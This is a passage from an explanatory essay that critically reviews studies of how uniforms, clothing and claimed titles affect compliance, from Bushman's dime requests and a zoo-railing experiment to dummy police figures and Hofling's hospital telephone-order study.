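The trouble is the business suit. In both experiments it more than doubled the share of people who said they had simply obeyed, compared with shabby clothes, and yet total compliance hardly changed. One explanation is that a suit does carry some authority but costs its wearer sympathy. The figures for altruism fit this. In 1984, half of the people who complied with the man in overalls gave an altruistic reason, compared with 16% for the suit and 10% for the firefighter. (Wilson groups the suit with the overalls here, but Chan's percentages put it much closer to the firefighter.)

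The other explanation is that the clothes changed how people explained their behaviour more than the behaviour itself. People asked why they have just given away a dime will look for a reason that fits the situation. "He told me to" sounds sensible if the order came from a firefighter but slightly foolish if it came from an unshaven man in greasy overalls, so in the second case people may say that they wanted to help the driver.

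Some of the fall in altruistic reasons would happen even if everyone reported their motives accurately. If the firefighter persuades many extra people who do not care about the driver, altruists make up a smaller share of those who comply. But their number should stay about the same, and Chan's percentages imply 11 altruists among the 49 people asked by the man in overalls and only four among the 51 asked by the firefighter. With counts this small, chance could explain much of the difference. Still, they suggest that some people who said they were obeying the firefighter would have given an altruistic reason if the man in overalls had asked them.

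The speed of compliance is better evidence than the reasons people gave, because it doesn't depend on their explanations. People who obey without question should be quick, and most of those who complied with the firefighter were. Those who complied with the man in the suit were about as slow as those who complied with the man in overalls, although they were about twice as likely to say they had simply obeyed, so their stated reasons look unreliable. Speed and stated reasons are consistent for the firefighter, though people may also hurry because they associate firefighters with emergencies.

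Bushman's team also classified how people refused. The categories in the second experiment were having no change, questioning the woman's authority, silence and hostility. Counting how many people questioned her authority when she wore each outfit would be a useful check on the obedience figures, because those who refused had no compliance to justify.

### Smart clothes and other requests

Other researchers have tested whether smart clothes help with requests that do not sound like orders, and several found that they do. In *Attire and charitable behavior*, three women asked 180 students in the hallways of their college to give to a national charity. Both men and women were more likely to donate when the collector wore "preppy" clothes than when she looked messy. In *The “Clean for Gene” Phenomenon*, shoppers were less likely to accept a political leaflet from a campaigner who looked "freaky"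 than from one who was conventionally dressed, and more likely to throw it away unread.

Both studies compare an acceptable appearance with an off-putting one. The messy clothes may have put people off without the smart clothes helping the collector at all, and that would not be an effect of authority.

Judd, Bull and Gahagan (1975), in *The Effects of Clothing Style upon the Reactions of a Stranger*, had a man ask people leaving a railway station to answer questions about advertising. On the first evening he dressed smartly, and 85 of 150 people agreed. On the second he was untidy, and about a third agreed, though the exact rate is uncertain because the published counts add up to 144 people, not 150. The difference was significant among women but not among men. Each outfit was tested on only one evening, and the man used a different exit on the second, so other differences between the evenings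 or exits could have affected the result.

Judd and colleagues also report a 1972 experiment in which S. Lambert played the market researcher herself. Her clothes had no significant overall effect, although older people responded to them. Clothes also influenced older people more in the 1975 experiment. But older people in that experiment were more likely to refuse regardless of what the man wore, while in Bushman's first experiment older people complied more. These studies therefore don't show that people become more obliging with age.

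Smart clothes may influence people even when nobody asks them for anything. *The Influence of Status on Pedestrians' Failure to Observe a Road-Safety Rule* (Gueguen and Pichot) recounts a 1955 experiment in which more pedestrians followed a man across the road against the signal when he wore a suit, tie and hat. Time magazine gives the ratio as three and a half to one, which is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. *The effect of pedestrian clothing in 18,000 road-crossing episodes* (North and Sheridan, 2004) reports that drivers were more likely to stop at a crossing for a smartly dressed pedestrian than for an unkempt one, although the law required them to stop for both. Pedestrians who follow a jaywalker are imitating him rather than complying with him, and drivers who stop for a well-dressed stranger may just be more polite to people they think are respectable.

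### No effect, and the reverse

The largest recent result in favour of a suit, from *The influence of signs of social class on compassionate responses* (Callaghan, Delgadillo and Kraus, 2022), is weaker than it looks. The researchers had a man stand at six locations on busy streets in New York and Chicago with a paper cup and a cardboard sign about homelessness. He collected $54.11 in a suit and tie, when 1,996 people passed him, and $21.15 in jeans and a T-shirt, when 2,540 people passed.

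Four gifts, two of $5 and two of $10, account for $30 of the money he received in the suit. Without them, he collected $24.11 from 21 people, or about $1.15 each, compared with about $1.18 each from the 18 people who gave when he wore jeans. In the suit, 1.25% of passers-by gave him something, compared with 0.71% in jeans, a difference that was not statistically significant. The suit may well have helped, but the claim that it more than doubled the takings depends on the four large gifts. Callaghan also held the cup himself and knew the hypothesis.

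In *Are Luxury Brand Labels and “Green” Labels Costly Signals of Social Status?*, Berger (2017) repeated a study by Nelissen and Meijers, who had found that strangers treated people better when their clothes carried a luxury logo. In some of Berger's trials, the person asking drew a cap blindly from a bag and did not know whether it carried a Lacoste logo, a label for organic products or no label, so this knowledge could not affect how they asked. In other trials the labels were on polo shirts, and the wearer could know which one they had on.

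In four experiments in Zurich and Bern, Berger's team asked 2,680 people to answer a short survey or give to a children's cancer charity. The luxury logo did not significantly increase survey participation or donations in any of them. In poorer neighbourhoods, fewer people agreed to the survey when the cap had a Lacoste logo, and donations were smaller when the shirt had one, though chance could explain both differences.

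Berger also asked passers-by to rate a photograph of a woman in the same kind of shirt. With the Lacoste logo, she seemed wealthier but less concerned for others. In an online follow-up by Callaghan and colleagues, people judged the man in the suit more trustworthy than the man in jeans. A suit may suggest a respectable job, whereas a small logo may suggest only spending. If so, some of what researchers call the effect of status could come from a vague impression that the wearer holds some office.

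Damon found the clearest reversal. Participants (68 in all) followed an average of 2.17 out of five directions when the woman giving them was dressed casually, and only 1.06 when the same woman wore professional dress. A strength of the study is that she gave the directions on video, so her clothes could not affect how the staff in the room behaved.

But most of the difference comes from two of the five directions, turning the paper over and leaving it on the desk. In the casual group 34% followed each of these, and in the professional group nobody followed either. Both directions were easy, so the total lack of compliance looks more like a difference in how someone ran the sessions than a response to clothes, although Damon's report does not establish this. A separate group of students rated the professional outfit only 2.73 on a scale from 1 (casual) to 5 (professional), so the study barely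 tested formal dress.

*Effects of Attractiveness and Nature of Request on Helping Behavior* (Cunningham, Hohl and colleagues, 1987) reports a field experiment in which students asked passers-by the way to a tennis club or a thrift shop. Some of the poorly dressed students apparently received the longest help. Time is an ambiguous measure of help, since people may explain more slowly to someone they think will get lost.

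These studies fit Bushman's finding that status is a weak and unreliable source of compliance. Its effect changes with the request, the neighbourhood and the kind of clothes. The studies do not test his finding about the uniform, because none of them included one.

### Whether people would still hand over the dime

Few, if any, studies since 2000 appear to have directly repeated Bushman's comparison of a uniform, a suit and shabby clothes. The evidence that a uniform beats a suit in this situation therefore still comes mainly from about 200 people who met one man and one woman in the 1980s. Repeats of older psychology experiments with larger samples usually find smaller effects, and there is no obvious reason to expect an exception here.

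The compliance rates are almost certainly out of date. Many people now carry no coins, and many drivers pay for parking by card or phone, so a demand for a dime would be harder to meet and would sound more like a trick. The 45% compliance rate for a man in greasy overalls might be far lower today. The gap between uniform and suit could remain, because these changes affect both conditions, but it could also shrink if hardly anyone complied with either.

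It is also unclear why Bushman's pedestrians over 30 complied more than those aged 16 to 30. If people become more willing to take orders as they get older, compliance should not have changed much since the 1980s. But if the older group complied more because they had grown up in a more deferential period, compliance should have fallen as younger generations replaced them. The younger group are now in their late fifties or older, so a new experiment could compare people of that age with the over-30s of the 1980s.

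## When the wearer leaves or was never there

Bickman and Bushman gave pedestrians orders that took less than a minute to carry out. Many official instructions apply for longer. Visitors have to stay behind a barrier, and drivers have to keep to a speed limit, long after the official who might enforce the rule has left, and often when no official was ever there.

An experiment in a zoo suggests that people comply less once the speaker has left, but it doesn't clearly show that compliance falls faster when the speaker wore a uniform than when they wore ordinary clothes. On the road, a uniform with nobody in it can slow traffic for a few days, most likely because drivers can't rule out a fine.

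### Strength, immediacy and number

The zoo experiment was a test of social impact theory, which the psychologist Bibb Latané developed to predict how much other people affect an individual. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, name three factors. Strength is the status, power or ability of the people exerting the influence. Immediacy is how close they are in space or time, and number is how many of them there are. Impact depends on the product of the three:

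$$\text{impact} = f(\text{strength} \times \text{immediacy} \times \text{number})$$

The factors multiply, so each has a larger effect when the others are high. A uniform should therefore have a large effect while its wearer is present and a much smaller one after the wearer leaves.

Each additional person adds less influence than the one before. If $N$ people push in the same direction, the theory puts their combined impact at $sN^t$, where $s$ is the impact of one person and $t$ is less than one. Latane and a colleague tested this on a university campus by asking 1,008 people to sign their names under "Yes" or "No" on questions about local newspapers. Some sheets already had up to 12 signatures in one of the columns. Latane and Wolf report that the curve $24N^{0.38}$ fitted well the percentage of people who went along with the earlier signatures when they would otherwise have disagreed.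 On that curve, the percentage is 24% with one earlier signature, and a second signature adds about 7 points, while a twelfth adds only 2.

The theory also predicts that a keeper who speaks to a family of five will affect each of them less than he would affect someone alone, because a group shares the impact.

The definition of strength is poorly suited to studying uniforms because it combines status with power, so a banker in a good suit and a policeman could both count as strong. Bushman's results suggest that the two affect strangers quite differently.

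### A keeper at the zoo

Sedikides and Jackson (1990), in *Social impact theory*, tested these ideas on 153 adults and 55 children who were visiting a zoo. A member of the research team asked them not to lean on the railing of an exhibit. The speaker wore either a keeper's outfit or casual clothes, and spoke in either an authoritative or a mild manner. The researchers recorded what the visitors did at four points:

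- before the request
- immediately after it, while the speaker was still there
- after the speaker had left
- in an adjacent room, with the speaker absent.

Measuring leaning before the request is useful because visitors who weren't leaning had nothing to stop doing. Some who were leaning would have straightened up within a minute or so anyway, which would inflate compliance for both outfits but should not create a difference between them.

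Visitors complied more with the keeper than with the casually dressed speaker. They also complied more when immediacy was high, meaning soon after the request and near the speaker, and less once the speaker was out of the way. The study's abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

The predictions about the number of targets also held. The only prediction that failed was that source, immediacy and number of targets would multiply each other's effects. For example, if 60% of visitors comply with the keeper and 40% with the casual speaker while each is present, and leaving halves the impact of both, the rates would fall to 30% and 20%, and the keeper's lead would shrink from 20 points to 10. Sedikides and Jackson looked for such effects and did not find them.

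This failure may be weak evidence, because the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If 208 visitors are divided equally into four groups and compliance is near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way for the gap between two groups, and about 27 for the difference between two such gaps. Comparisons between one moment and the next can be more precise, since the same people appear in both. But visitors also come in families, and a parent who pulls a child off a railing produces two compliers at once, so the responses are not all independent.

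The theory also leaves $f$ unspecified. If $f$ were a logarithm, the product would become a sum, and the keeper's lead would stay the same size after he left, even though the three factors multiply inside $f$. Because the theory can fit either pattern, it doesn't predict much about this question, and a researcher would have to fix $f$ in advance to test it properly.

### One dime and a railing

Bickman reported in *The Social Power of a Uniform* that compliance did not depend on whether the guard stayed to watch. His study and the zoo study differ on whether overall compliance declined when the wearer was absent, but neither found that absence removed the uniform's advantage over ordinary clothes.

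The most plausible reason for the difference is that a pedestrian hands over a dime once and is done, while a zoo visitor has to keep off the railing the whole time he is near it. The visitor may lean on it without thinking, because a railing is comfortable to lean on while watching an animal.

Suppose that in every minute after the speaker leaves, 5% of the people still complying stop. After $t$ minutes, the share still complying is $0.95^t$, which is 95% after one minute, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty. At that rate, compliance with Bickman's guard would have fallen by about 5 percentage points in the time it took a pedestrian to reach the parking meter, which is too small a drop to detect with 12 people in each group. So both results are what one would expect if the wearer's absence weakens a uniform's effect slowly and at the same rate in both places.

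The length of the delay could also matter by itself. Bickman's pedestrian acted within seconds of the guard's departure, with the order fresh in mind and a man waiting for the money. The zoo visitor had time to forget, or to decide that the railing looked solid enough. Researchers could separate the effect of delay from the effect of being told not to do something by having a guard ask people to do one thing later, such as drop an envelope into a box at the far end of a park. If most people still did it after ten minutes, delay alone would not explain the zoo result.

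The measurement in the next room has a different problem, which is that a request not to lean on one exhibit's railing does not clearly cover another's. Visitors who leaned there may have thought the rule no longer applied, so their leaning may not have been disobedience. The uniform might also affect how widely people apply the rule, since an instruction sounds like zoo policy when it comes from a keeper but like advice about one railing when it comes from a man in shorts.

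People can forget a rule and still accept that the keeper had every right to make it, so the decline is weak evidence against legitimacy. The keeper's uniform also fitted the request far better than a firefighter's fits a demand for parking money. A keeper may know that the railing is loose or that the animal bites, and can probably have a stubborn visitor removed. Legitimacy, expertise and a mild threat could each explain why people complied with the keeper, and the design does not separate them.

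### A uniform on the corner

A uniformed figure at a road junction can affect drivers without asking them for anything. Sigelman and Sigelman (1976), in *Authority and Conformity*, observed 726 drivers at four junctions in Lubbock, Texas, and counted how many turned right on a red light where this was prohibited. Some drivers arrived alone, and others arrived behind a driver who made the illegal turn. In both situations, a uniformed figure was sometimes standing at the corner.

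This is probably the study Johnson describes, in which the uniform did not belong to any local police force. If so, the person at the corner had no power to stop anyone, and an attentive driver might have worked that out.

The uniform significantly reduced illegal turns overall and among drivers with no lawbreaker ahead of them, but its effect disappeared when the car in front turned illegally. Having a lawbreaker ahead also increased violations more with the uniform present than without it, because the bad example removed the uniform's restraint as well as tempting drivers to turn.

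The car in front may have tested the threat for the drivers behind it. A driver who is unsure whether the figure on the corner will act sees someone else break the law in front of it without consequence, so a ticket now seems much less likely. If drivers had held back out of respect for the law or its representative, one stranger's bad behaviour should have mattered less, since the law and the uniform had not changed.

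Imitation is a serious rival explanation, though. Drivers copy the car ahead for many reasons, and some may have concluded that they had misread the sign and the turn was legal. The bad example also increased violations when there was no uniform and so no threat to test. The increase was larger when the uniform was present, which fits the idea of a failed threat rather well, but the same difference would appear if most drivers copied the car in front and ignored everything else.

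Women and drivers over 30 were more hesitant in front of the uniform than men and younger drivers, and women were especially likely to follow a lawbreaker who ignored the uniform. The age difference resembles the one in Bushman's first experiment. The drivers were all "Anglo" (white and not Hispanic), so the study cannot show how anyone else in Lubbock reacted to a police-style uniform in the 1970s. People with different experiences of the police might have responded more or less strongly.

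### Constable Scarecrow

In September 2018, the Coquitlam detachment of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in British Columbia and two city governments introduced Constable Scarecrow, a metal figure used in place of a live officer. Simpson (2020), in *Constable Scarecrow*, describes it as a life-size photograph of a traffic officer in a cap and reflective vest, aiming a radar device, printed on sheet metal and cut to his outline. Workers bolted it upright to poles and street signs.

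A real radar recorder behind the figure logged the speed of every passing vehicle before, during and after a deployment of several weeks. According to the RCMP, the study covered two arterial roads, which carry traffic towards regional highways, and two residential streets.

On the arterial roads, a smaller share of vehicles broke the speed limit when the cardboard police officer was there. The share fell sharply in the first few days, then the effect tapered off. According to iNFOnews' *Study finds cardboard cops effective at reducing speed*, traffic eventually returned to normal. On the residential streets, the cardboard officer made no significant difference.

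The size of the effect at its peak is harder to establish. Tri-City News' *This fake cop will make you slow down. Here's why* gives a "20% change in behaviour", which could mean a fifth fewer speeders or a drop of 20 percentage points. If half of all vehicles were speeding before, the first would leave 40% speeding and the second 30%. The figure also can't describe the whole deployment if the effect had worn off by the end.

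*Reducing speeding via inanimate police presence* (Simpson, McCutcheon and Lal, 2020), the full evaluation, has an obvious conflict of interest, because McCutcheon worked for the RCMP and Lal for the City of Coquitlam. This matters less than it would in a street experiment, because radar measurements don't depend on what the researchers hope to find. A bigger worry is that the study covered only two arterial roads. Thousands of passing cars can give a precise estimate for those two, but it may not apply to other roads.

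The effect faded about as one would expect if drivers realize that the officer is a metal figure. Most people on a commuter road on Tuesday also drove along it on Monday. If the figure fools each driver only once and 70% of the traffic is daily regulars, then by the second day it affects only the other 30%. Even those newcomers may not slow down for long, because they see regulars drive at full speed past what looks like a policeman, much as the Lubbock drivers saw the car in front turn. In practice the effect took longer than a day to fade, so some drivers must have needed several looks to recognize the figure, or kept slowing down in case the officer was real.

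The figure's failure on residential streets is harder to explain. Local drivers would recognise it quickly, but they should still have slowed down on the first day. There may have been too few cars to show a brief slowdown, or too few speeders to begin with. Simpson does not settle the question, and with only two streets, the result could also reflect peculiarities of the sites.

The figure cost $360, less than a few hours of a real officer's presence, according to Simpson. Several other police forces in western Canada installed similar figures. Somebody stole Kelowna's, called Constable Warren Ning, from outside a primary school only a few days after it went up.

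### Empty police cars

Unlike a metal constable, an empty police car is real police property, and an approaching driver often cannot tell whether anyone is inside. *Examining Instrumented Roadways for Speed-Related Problems* (Katz, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compared empty decoy cars with real enforcement in Stafford County, Virginia. Sensors counted vehicles going at least 10 mph over the limit while the sheriff's office sent out decoy cars, deputies who issued citations, and trailers that displayed each driver's speed.

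The researchers called a measure successful if the number of speeders fell significantly and fell more than on a comparison road. They estimated the chance of success more than one day after the measure ended, when the car or deputy was gone.

| Measure | Times used | Shortest and longest use | Estimated chance of success after more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy car | 7 | 26 hours to 11 days | 7.6% |
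| Deputy issuing citations | 28 | 20 minutes to 4 hours | 3.0% |
| Speed trailer | 9 | 2 hours to 7 days | 2.7% |

Katz and colleagues conclude that the cheapest measure seems to have the biggest impact. The decoy cars did have the largest estimated effect, but with a 7.6% chance of success, they nearly always failed to produce a detectable lasting change. The comparison is also unfair to the deputies, who usually stayed for about an hour, while the cars stood there for days. The researchers acknowledge that this difference probably influenced the result, although duration was not a significant predictor in their model.

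The bigger problem is that most of the successes could be due to chance. Across all measures and time periods, the researchers found 69 successes in 2,285 opportunities, or 3%. If they used the conventional 5% threshold for significance and none of the measures had any effect, about 2.5% of the tests, or 57, would still show a significant fall. The difference between decoy cars and the other measures was statistically significant, but it is based on seven deployments, and during one of them a speed trailer stood on the same road for the same 26 hours. The study was also not an experiment, because the sheriff's office chose where and when to use each measure.

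The study therefore gives very little support to the idea that an empty police car changes driving after it is gone, though it suggests that any effect is local. The estimated chance of success fell from 3.8% one mile from the measure to 0.7% at six miles, which makes sense if drivers slow down where they expect to get caught.

### How a metal officer borrows real power

A dummy officer cannot issue a fine, but drivers who see the dummy know that real officers can. Speeding has a known penalty, unlike keeping the dime in Bickman's study, and a figure with a radar device suggests that the driver may be about to be fined.

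The driver doesn't have to be convinced, either. Let $q$ be the chance that the officer is real and will issue a ticket, $F$ the fine, and $b$ what the driver gains by not slowing down. A driver who cares only about money slows down if

$$qF > b$$

Suppose the fine is $150 and the gain from speeding is worth $3. Braking is then the better choice whenever $q$ is above 2%, so even a driver who is 90% sure that the policeman is made of metal should still brake. French and Raven would call this coercive power. It works only if drivers have some reason to expect a fine. In a country where the police never fined anyone for speeding, a metal policeman would give them no such reason to brake.

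The same inequality explains why the effect fades. A regular driver who recognises the figure puts $q$ near zero, and the fine no longer matters, however large it is. Police can counter this by making recognition less reliable, and they seem to have understood this. Tri-City News reports that the Coquitlam police planned to use the figure alongside real officers who would fine speeders. The sheriff's office in Williamson County, Texas, put up cardboard deputies, and the sheriff told WORLD Radio's *Kicker* that "you never know if it's the real deal or not". Police Magazine reports that when a member of the public predicted drivers would soon catch on, the deputy in the photograph replied that he and his colleagues would then sit there for real.

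If a real officer took the figure's place on one day in twenty, the expected fine in the example would be $7.50, still more than the $3 gain. The police could therefore get most of the deterrence for a small part of the staffing cost, provided drivers can't tell the officer from the figure in time. This is only a calculation, because none of these police forces appears to have compared a mixed schedule with a dummy alone.

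Drivers may also slow down because a policeman reminds them of a law they accept. On Tyler's account of legitimacy, that would be enough without any fear of a fine. People stop noticing a reminder that never changes, so the fading does not rule this out. The speed trailers in Virginia were reminders without a threat, and they did about as well as the deputies, but there were so few successes that the comparison is nearly worthless. A better test would be to put up two identical metal officers and label one, in large letters, as a dummy. If drivers slowed down equally for both, fear of a fine could not be the main reason. Fear seems the more likely explanation for now, mostly because drivers in Lubbock stopped holding back after someone else got away with it.

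Drivers who have learned that the policeman by the road is usually a metal dummy might also take longer to brake for a real one, which would weaken the threat that dummies depend on. There is a hint of this in the Virginia study, where each earlier measure on a road cut the odds of success for the next by 6%, so ten would cut them by almost half. Katz and colleagues suggest that drivers become used to such measures, but also that the earlier ones may have left fewer speeders to slow down.

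## "Dr Smith" on the telephone: a claimed title in hospitals

A man who claims to be a doctor over the telephone doesn't need to look like one. In 1966 Charles Hofling and four colleagues reported that a stranger calling himself Dr Smith had telephoned 22 nurses and told each of them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of a drug. Twenty-one of them set out to do it.

The study is weak evidence that nurses will obey anyone who claims to be a doctor, though it is often taken as proof. The researchers tried only one kind of call, so they could not tell how much the title contributed. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson had a caller use a real doctor's name, and only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Those nurses knew the drug and could ask colleagues about it, and either could be why most of them refused.

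### The call

Simply Psychology's teaching page *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes telephone calls to nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. The caller, a member of the research team, claimed to be a Dr Smith who worked in psychiatry, and whom the nurses had never met. His first instruction was to check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. It was there, in a box labelled with a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He then told the nurse to give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

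The nurse had four good reasons to refuse:

- The caller was a stranger, and the nurse could not confirm who he was.
- Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone instruction.
- Astroten was not on the ward's stock list.
- The dose was twice the maximum on the box.

None of these required any medical knowledge beyond reading a label.

Astroten was a sugar pill that the researchers had invented. The call lasted at most ten minutes, and ended sooner if the nurse complied, refused, left to consult someone, got upset or failed to find the drug. A hidden observer on the ward stepped in once the nurse approached the patient with the pills or began to contact another professional. No patient took the pills, although in some retellings, including a teaching page by the science publisher JoVE, the nurses administer the drug.

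The figure of 21 therefore counts nurses who began to comply. A nurse who had taken out the pills could still have reread the label at the bedside and stopped. Most would probably have given the pills, since they had already handled the box once, but 21 is the most who could have done so.

### What the nurses said afterwards

Twenty-one out of 22 is 95%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 100% after correcting for the small sample. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. The rate is higher than the 65% of Milgram's volunteers who went on to the strongest shock, but the tasks have little in common, since Milgram's volunteers thought they were already hurting someone and nothing had yet happened to Mr Jones.

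The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. Of the 21 who complied, about half said they had not noticed the overdose. The rest had noticed it and assumed a doctor's dose must be safe.

So only about ten or eleven of the 22 nurses knowingly set out to give too much. The others made a mistake that can happen without any pressure from a doctor. PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, describes a nurse who gave ten times the intended dose of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The nurse used 32 vials to make up the dose without finding that odd or checking with anyone.

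The nurses' accounts may not be accurate. A nurse who saw the limit and ignored it might have said they missed it. Another might have been ashamed of not reading the label and claimed to have trusted the doctor's judgement. These false accounts would distort the split in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious which was more common.

The order had obviously come by telephone, but the nurses said that many doctors gave orders this way and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. The rule against telephone orders therefore had little force in practice, and refusing could make a nurse's working life very difficult. *Whistle-blowing and duty of candour in the National Health Service*, a history of the British health service, describes a similar culture in the 1960s, when managers expected nurses to obey automatically and could discipline them for querying an instruction.

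The caller could not do anything to the nurses, but a real Dr Smith could have. Nearly everyone who had rung the ward claiming to be a doctor had presumably been one, so a nurse who believed the caller was a doctor was making a sensible guess, like a driver who brakes for someone who is probably a policeman. The order to exceed the dose was a better reason for suspicion than the call itself.

The nurses who thought the dose must be safe were relying on the caller's expertise. The complaints about angry doctors suggest some fear of punishment. Nurses also routinely take instructions from doctors, which is legitimate power in French and Raven's sense. The interviews do not show how much each of these mattered.

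Milgram had another explanation, the agentic state, in which people who obey see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for the result. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form fits this, since it put the responsibility on him. However, as Simply Psychology points out, nobody asked the nurses whether they felt responsible. In a later survey, *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students’ experiences with compliance behaviours*, most students said they had followed an authority's instructions partly because they did not expect to be held responsible.

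A sense of personal responsibility may also distinguish nurses who refuse orders. For *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, Krackow and Blass (1995) sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses about orders they had felt were potentially harmful. According to JoVE, those who had refused reported a stronger sense of personal responsibility than those who had complied. This supports Milgram only modestly, because a nurse who has carried out a harmful order has a motive to say afterwards that the doctor was responsible.

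### What other nurses said they would do

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse, including all 21 student nurses and 10 of the 12 graduate nurses.

The students are a poor comparison for nurses in charge of a ward at night. Simply Psychology reports that the two groups were said to match closely on professional experience, among other things, but that is hard to believe because nearly two thirds of one group were still students. Using only the 12 graduates is safer. Two of them (17%) did not say they would refuse, whereas 95% of the nurses who were telephoned began to comply. After correction for small samples, the gap is 70 percentage points, with an interval of about 46 to 94.

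The questionnaire also made the problem much easier to spot. Someone who reads about a nurse being told to give 20 mg of a drug with a 10 mg limit can hardly miss the overdose, whereas half of the nurses who complied with the real call said they had missed it. Differences in attention therefore explain some of the gap between the questionnaire answers and the nurses' response to the call. Unless the interviews were badly misleading, they can't explain all of it, because about ten of the telephoned nurses noticed the overdose and went ahead, and at most one noticed it and refused.

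Bickman's students were similarly wrong about how people would respond to a guard, and newer studies suggest that people are especially optimistic about themselves. Simply Psychology describes a 2025 study by Mazzocco and colleagues in which 414 adults read about Milgram's experiment. They predicted much less obedience than he had found, and less for themselves than for others. Telling half of them the real figure of 65% did not significantly change their predictions for themselves. In *Conformity, obedience, and the Better than Average Effect in health professional students* (2021), Violato, King and Bulut found that students in the health professions also expected to resist authority better than their peers would. JoVE reports that several of Hofling's own investigators had not expected many nurses to comply.

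### The missing comparison

Hofling's team measured the compliance rate with the title, $p_1$, as 0.95 and did not measure the rate without it, $p_0$.

Comparing the doctor with a caller who said he was a porter would be nearly meaningless, because porters don't prescribe drugs. No nurse would have given Mr Jones anything at a porter's request, so $p_0$ would have been close to zero and the title would seem to have raised compliance by nearly 95 points. But the title is what makes the caller's request a medical order, whereas anyone can ask a pedestrian for a dime, and the guard's uniform in Bickman's study only made that request more effective.

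More useful comparisons would keep the doctor and change something else. Suppose Dr Smith had ordered 10 mg, which the label allowed. If 95% of nurses had complied with that too, the overdose would have made no difference to compliance, and the study would be mainly about nurses who don't check labels. If he had not been in a hurry, some nurses might have taken time to look again or ring someone. A caller who claimed to be the hospital's pharmacist would have had a doctor's knowledge of the drug but no right to prescribe it. That comparison could have helped separate the effect of expertise from that of rank.

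The caller also had help that an ordinary impostor would not have. The drug he asked for was not on the stock list, but the nurse found it in the cabinet because the researchers had put it there. This was the only part of his story that the nurse checked, and finding it true must have looked like good evidence that he worked at the hospital. A hoaxer ringing from outside, like the ones who have posed as police officers on the telephone, would have had to guess what was in the cabinet. The 95% figure therefore probably overstates the compliance a stranger could get with the title alone.

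The caller's promise to arrive in ten minutes would also have helped him persuade the nurses. An impostor has good reason to stay away, so a man who says he is on his way sounds genuine. The promise also meant that a nurse who had done nothing would soon have to explain why to him in person.

### A real doctor's name and a familiar drug

Rank and Jacobson thought that Hofling's call was too far from ordinary hospital practice, and changed three things to bring it closer.

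| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the caller gave | "Dr Smith", whom no nurse had met | A real doctor whose name the nurses knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which the researchers had invented | Valium, a common sedative |
| Help from colleagues | Seeking advice ended the trial | Nurses could consult colleagues freely |
| Began to comply | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

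The samples are tiny, but the difference is far too large to be luck. The raw difference is 84 percentage points. Corrected for small samples, it is 77, with a confidence interval from about 58 to 96.

The second caller had the more credible claim to authority, because the nurses knew that the doctor he named worked with them. If nurses had obeyed Dr Smith mainly because his claim to be a doctor was credible, more of them should have obeyed the second caller, but almost none did. This is the best evidence from either study that the title was not enough by itself.

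An impostor who uses a known doctor's name is easier to check. The nurses may have known the doctor's voice, or known that he never prescribed so much Valium, and they could have rung him back. Some of the refusals may therefore have come from doubts about the caller. If so, a title's effect depends on how easily people can check it, and they have nothing to check a stranger's name against.

The drug may have mattered more. A nurse who had never heard of Astroten had only the label to set against a doctor's judgement, and a doctor might have good reason to exceed the labelled dose. A nurse who gives Valium regularly knows the usual dose and the effects of an overdose, and is more likely to notice a strange dose. But noticing alone can't explain the result. If every nurse in Hofling's study who overlooked the overdose had noticed it and refused, compliance would have fallen to about half,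 not to 11%. The nurses who trusted Dr Smith's judgement would also have had to refuse, and knowing the drug could plausibly have led them to do so.

JoVE attributes the fall in compliance to the chance to discuss the order with others. This is plausible, but Hofling's nurses were not forbidden to ask for help. The call could end with a nurse going for advice, and apparently 21 of them did not try it. They probably lacked a colleague nearby. A nurse alone at night has to put the telephone down, find someone and admit to doubting a doctor while he is in a desperate hurry. If another nurse is in the room, a look is enough to show doubt.

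Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can interact naturally with others will not give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. Their result supports this when both conditions hold, but it can't show whether either alone would be enough, or whether the doctor's familiar name raised or lowered compliance. The two studies also used different nurses and were published eleven years apart, and nurses may have become more willing to refuse in that time.

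Separating the effects of the three changes would take eight versions of the call, one for each combination of a known or unknown doctor, a familiar or unfamiliar drug, and a nurse who is alone or with others. With 20 nurses for each version, researchers would need 160 nurses. They could then test each change by comparing the 80 nurses who had it with the 80 who did not. If about half the nurses complied, the margin of error for the difference would be about 15 percentage points either way, which is precise enough for effects of the size at issue here.

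It would be hard to persuade an ethics committee to approve a repeat of Hofling's study. The nurses had not agreed to take part, and JoVE reports that they felt embarrassment, guilt and mild anxiety afterwards. They had also learned something unpleasant about themselves at work. Simply Psychology found no modern repeat of the telephone call on real wards, and most of the newer experiments use simulated patients.

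### A senior doctor in the room

In *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues tested 48 hospital teams on a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior doctor came in and ordered procainamide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, at the wrong dose and by the wrong method. Exactly half the teams followed the order, with an interval of about 36% to 64% around that rate.

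Teams that were poor at challenging the order were more likely to follow it, but this is close to true by definition, since a team that challenges an order successfully does not carry it out. A more informative finding is that teams were more likely to comply when the actor behaved more hierarchically, although his claimed rank was the same throughout. Dr Smith's success may also have depended partly on how he spoke. However, the actor may have become more commanding with teams that were already giving way, so his manner may not have caused their compliance.

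Delaloye and colleagues, like Hofling, had no condition in which someone else gave the order. Some teams might have given a wrong dose without the senior doctor, and others might have followed the same suggestion from a junior colleague. The rate also differed significantly between hospitals, which could be explained by local habits or by differences in how the actors played the part.

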